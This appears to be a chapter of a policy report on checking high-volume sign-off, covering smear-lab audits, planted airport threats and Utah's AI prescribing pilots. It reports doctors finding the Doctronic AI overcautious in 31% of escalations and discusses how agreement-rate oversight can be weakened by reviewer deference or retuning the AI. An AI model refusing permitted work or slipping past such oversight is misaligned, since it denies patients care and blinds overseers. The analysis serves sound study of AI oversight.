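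Another rule applies when a patient's smear shows a high-grade lesion or cancer. The laboratory must re-examine that patient's negative smears from the previous five years, if it still has them. This finds the mistakes that mattered most, but the harm may already have been done. Chem-Bio, a Wisconsin laboratory, misread the smears of two women who later died of cervical cancer. It paid the maximum fine for reckless homicide, $20,000, which the judge called "absolutely inadequate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Fined in Fatal Pap-Smear Case*.

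### Planted errors

Airport security officers almost never see a real bomb, which makes one easy to miss (the low-prevalence effect). Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the system shows officers threats more often, gives them feedback and measures how many they catch. At many airports subject to EU rules, officers who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

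Officers at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the planted threats. But that figure is useful only if the fakes resemble real threats. Otherwise, an officer could score well by learning to recognise the fakes and still miss a carefully hidden weapon. When 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. They found these problems in 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

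Medicine has used the idea much less. CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* reports that known "controls" are uncommon in the pathology of cell samples. Screeners do take proficiency tests with slides whose diagnosis is known, but they know they are being tested. Moriarty thinks the tests have mainly made people better at taking them. The CFPB orders and state insurance laws described earlier don't require planted errors either.

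Planted defects would suit high-volume sign-off quite well. If a company slipped four defective documents a day into a signatory's queue of 400, it would have 80 results after a month of 20 working days. A signatory who caught 32 of them would have a measured catch rate of 40%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Refusal rates and time logs don't measure the catch rate directly.

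A company that tests signatories with fake lawsuits or prescriptions would have to stop every fake before it reached a court or pharmacy. This is harder than at an airport, where software can tell the officer immediately that the weapon was not real. The company would also have to invent plausible mistakes. A signatory who is good at spotting a wrong dose may still miss an omission that nobody thought to plant, so planted errors cannot replace an audit of real work.

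### Pay, refusal and published rates

Before CLIA, some screeners earned more by reading slides faster, just as Ricky Joe Nelson earned more by approving more online prescriptions. An hourly wage removes that motive and, unlike a collaborating physician's flat fee, pays for the time spent reviewing. A salary also removes the motive, but salaried signatories can still face pressure if the company promotes or dismisses people based on their output. CLIA's regulation limits the number of slides a screener may read but doesn't control how laboratories pay for that work.

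A protected right to refuse would bar the company from cutting someone's pay or ending their contract for sending an item back. Signatories would also need a protection that Done's clinicians lacked, against the company quietly passing the refused item to someone more willing to sign. The next signatory should at least see that a colleague refused and why. The right to refuse would be hard to enforce, since an employer can usually find another reason to let someone go, but a record of refusals would make a pattern of retaliation easier to prove.

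The refusal rate is easy to calculate. Cervical-smear laboratories already track something similar, because they must compile their diagnoses every year and compare each screener's results with those of the whole laboratory. A screener who finds far fewer abnormalities than colleagues with similar slides will stand out. The American Society of Cytopathology's 15% minimum for whole-slide examinations is a similar check on how often screeners look beyond what the computer selected.

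Publishing such rates would let patients, courts and regulators make the comparison too. But a low rate may only mean that the drafts were good. The rate is also easy to manipulate, because signatories can send back documents over trivial formatting problems, and a company that dislikes refusals can set a target, as Cerebral did for prescribing. Publishing both the share of defective items that signatories sent back and the share of sound items they sent back would be more informative. That requires an audit or planted errors to establish which items were defective.

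### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it measures | Main cost | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume cap | Number of items reviewed | More signatories | Treat the maximum as a quota, or overstate hours |
| Time log | How long a file was open | Low if software keeps it | Leave files open |
| Audit sample | Errors left in finished work | Skilled people to re-examine items | Choose tidy items or a lenient auditor |
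| Planted errors | Attention to known types of error | Making realistic fakes and withdrawing them | Learn to recognise the fakes |
| Pay unrelated to approvals | Nothing, but removes a motive | Possibly lower output | Reward volume through promotions |
| Protected right to refuse | Nothing, but makes refusal safer | Delays and lost sales | Send the item to someone else |
| Published refusal rate | How often the signatory says no | Low | Refuse harmless items |

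Only audits and planted errors test whether the signatory catches mistakes, so a regulator should probably begin with one of them. Audits need not take too much time. An auditor who spends ten minutes on each of 15 randomly chosen documents a day would need two and a half hours, and would reach 300 documents in 20 working days. For a signatory who approves 400 a day, that sample is less than 4% of the output. The regulator could then use the results to set each signatory's cap, with lower caps for those who miss more errors. CLIA's regulation already calls for this, but Bredt estimates that almost every screener has the same limit.

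## What have Utah's AI prescribing trials shown about doctors' sign-off?

Cervical-smear laboratories audit the people who read the slides. Utah is using similar checks to decide when an AI system may prescribe without a doctor approving each prescription. Doctors first review everything the AI recommends, and if they agree with it often enough, the company can move to lighter review. Doctronic, the first company to launch, has promising early results, but they come from a small number of cases that its own doctors judged.

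### How Utah waives a licensing rule

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can exempt a company from specific state rules through a "regulatory mitigation agreement". According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agreement needs the signature of the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice or end it at any time.

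The agreements suspend only state enforcement. Federal law still applies, although the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Doctronic's three phases

Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025 and launched in January 2026. Its AI can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process:

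1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of prescription records.
3. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests.
4. It either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews it afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

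Other accounts of these phases differ. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that the first 250 applied to each drug class. The signed contract set the threshold at 250 patients across the whole service, but according to the office's FAQ, the state has since changed the rule. Each "medication group" now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can enter phase 2. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as review of a 10% sample, which is closer to the contract's phase 3. The contract requires review of every phase 2 renewal, and the FAQ lists no change to that requirement.

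Counting by group makes the trial more informative. Under the original rule, most of the 250 patients could have been taking blood-pressure tablets, which would have shown little about how the AI handles blood thinners. The contract lists at least nine drug classes. If those are the groups, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group can move on.

### What the doctors agreed with

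In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports percentages without a case count and describes the sample as small. The last column shows what those percentages would mean for 250 requests.

| Result | Share | Out of 250 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 180 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of those | 164 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of those | 175 |
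| AI passed the case to a doctor | 28% of requests | 70 |
| Doctor agreed that it should have | 69% of those | 48 |
| Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 31% of those | 22 |

Across both kinds of decision, the first doctor agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. Most disagreements were about the AI being too cautious, which the state welcomed in a new system, according to the data sheet quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026).

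The 97% figure makes the AI look better than the 91% figure does because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not accepted, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If two doctors had reviewed every recommended renewal, the share that both accepted could not have exceeded 91%.

Still, when the first doctor disagreed, they had asked for more information, which doesn't mean the renewal was dangerous. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements it analysed as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

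The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in their agreeing with its AI. They still sent back 9% of the recommended renewals, about six times the share of lawsuits that Ralph Gulko rejected at Pressler and Pressler. The state had begun an independent review by about August.

A more basic problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient did not mention failing kidneys, the doctor and the AI could easily make the same mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a full medical record can contain laboratory results, blood-pressure trends and notes about a drug another doctor has stopped. It also acknowledges that this information matters most for chronic disease, which Doctronic's renewals mainly treat.

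The office still recommended encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring it. It estimated that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of them. It also argued that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny, since a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. That is a fair defence of using the AI in place of current practice, but if doctors' ordinary review is so cursory, agreement with them is a low standard for the AI to meet.

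### What 250 cases can rule out

If doctors checked 250 renewals perfectly and found no harmful errors, the 3/n rule from the discussion of audits would put the error rate below 1.2% with 95% confidence. If they caught only 40% of errors, that upper limit would rise to 3%. A service that issued 10,000 renewals a month could then make up to 300 harmful errors a month even though the trial found none.

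The next table shows the chance that a trial includes at least one harmful error. The larger trial combines Doctronic's original first two phases, assuming one renewal per patient.

| True rate of harmful errors | 250 renewals | 1,250 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 12% |

So 250 cases are enough to reveal an AI that often makes bad mistakes, provided the doctors recognise them, but far too few to rule out a rare, fatal one. The early patients may also differ from later ones, for instance if people with simple conditions are more willing to try a chatbot.

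The AI can change too. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. About 9% of all requests were escalations that doctors considered overcautious. If Doctronic adjusts the AI to approve those, the AI may also approve some requests that it was right to escalate. The earlier agreement rate would not reflect this, so a substantial change should require a new round of review.

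Phase 3 would eventually provide more data. At 1,000 renewals a month, doctors would check 50 to 100 each month, or 600 to 1,200 in a year. Finding no errors in a year would put the error rate below 0.5% with 600 checks or 0.25% with 1,200, again assuming the doctors caught every error. But by then patients would already have received the drugs.

### Agreement as a pass mark

Doctronic's contract requires the company to measure agreement but does not set a rate it must reach. Utah's later contracts are more specific. Legion Health, an online psychiatry clinic, needs over 98% agreement in its first stage and over 99% in its second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

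Nolla Health's AI goes further than renewals and issues new prescriptions for mild acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. It can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, and must turn away or escalate patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne.

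| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants | Start topical acne treatment |
| Doctor approves first | 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
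| Later checks | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement needed | No figure in contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

The state's FAQ describes Nolla's last stage slightly differently, as a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases. It also says that two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. If each doctor caught 40% of errors and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 64%. But they would probably miss some of the same errors, because both would see the same information.

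Doctronic's 91% agreement with the first doctor would fail both Legion's and Nolla's tests. Its 97% under the more generous two-doctor measure would pass Nolla's test but still fail Legion's. The state therefore needs to define agreement as carefully as it sets the threshold.

Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 cases. An AI that is wrong 4% of the time would pass with 98.4% agreement if its reviewers caught 40% of the errors and accepted every correct decision. A perfect AI would fail if the reviewers wrongly objected to 3% of its decisions. If Legion's reviewers agree with each other only about as often as Doctronic's apparently did, 98% agreement with the AI might even be a sign that they are deferring to it. Legion's narrower list of drugs should make agreement easier, though.

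A strict threshold also gives the company's own reviewers a reason not to object, because a fifth disagreement could delay its progress. Nolla must also meet a more objective test, which is that its AI must not miss a single "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block or escalate the request. An auditor can check this without deciding whose medical judgment was better, provided the patient's information is accurate.

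### Doctors object

Utah's medical board learned about Doctronic's pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

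The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. They added that medical specialists had vetted the pilot before launch and that the board's role was advisory. Their reply answered the immediate safety concern better than the objection to later phases, in which a doctor would no longer review each renewal before the patient got the drug.

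In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, focused on those later phases and argued that agreement rates alone cannot show that an AI is safe to work on its own. It wanted independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems or works less well for some groups of patients. The college also warned about automation bias. That bias could affect the trial's results as well as routine use, because doctors who trust the AI too much will raise its agreement rate.

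The state has since acted on some of the criticism. It removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, from Doctronic's list, and set up a working group with the medical board. Outside evaluators will also vet new proposals. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported in March that Doctronic still does not alert the doctor who wrote the original prescription, although the renewal appears in Surescripts.

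### Where the trials stand in December 2026

Doctronic was still in phase 1 about seven months after its launch. In July it expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's initial 12-month term ended in October, and the office had to decide whether to extend it, so its status in December is uncertain. Legion's current stage is also unclear. The state announced Nolla's pilot in early October, so it is probably still in its first stage, in which doctors approve every prescription.

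If none of the companies has advanced, Utah has so far tested AI prescribing only with doctors checking it. The trials provide evidence that the doctors and the AI usually agree, but little evidence about whether the doctors' review prevents harm or what would happen if it stopped.

### Who is liable once no doctor reviews the prescription?

Every prescription goes out under a doctor's licence, and a doctor's name will stay on it even when no doctor has seen it. According to the state's FAQ, a doctor approves each refill either directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". The company must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or pay claims itself.

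In Doctronic's contract, the licensing division agreed not to discipline a doctor who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. In the later phases, this would amount to nominal sign-off with the state's permission. It is much safer than Adrian Talbot's pre-signed opioid prescriptions, because it excludes controlled substances and pharmacists know that an AI issued the renewal. But a doctor with little risk of losing a licence would have less reason to insist on checking the renewals.

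Patients can still sue. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not decided whether Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs. In its terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it could not be liable for malpractice and tried to cap damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one drug every month at $4 per renewal would pay $24 in six months, so the cap would be $200.

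In May the state's AI office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. It reasoned that Doctronic was "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure". Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bans such disclaimers from the start.

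The AI could renew a blood thinner that a patient should have stopped taking, and the patient could have a serious bleed. Holding only the named doctor liable would make that doctor a "moral crumple zone" in Elish's sense, because the company chose the questions, the records and the threshold for escalation.
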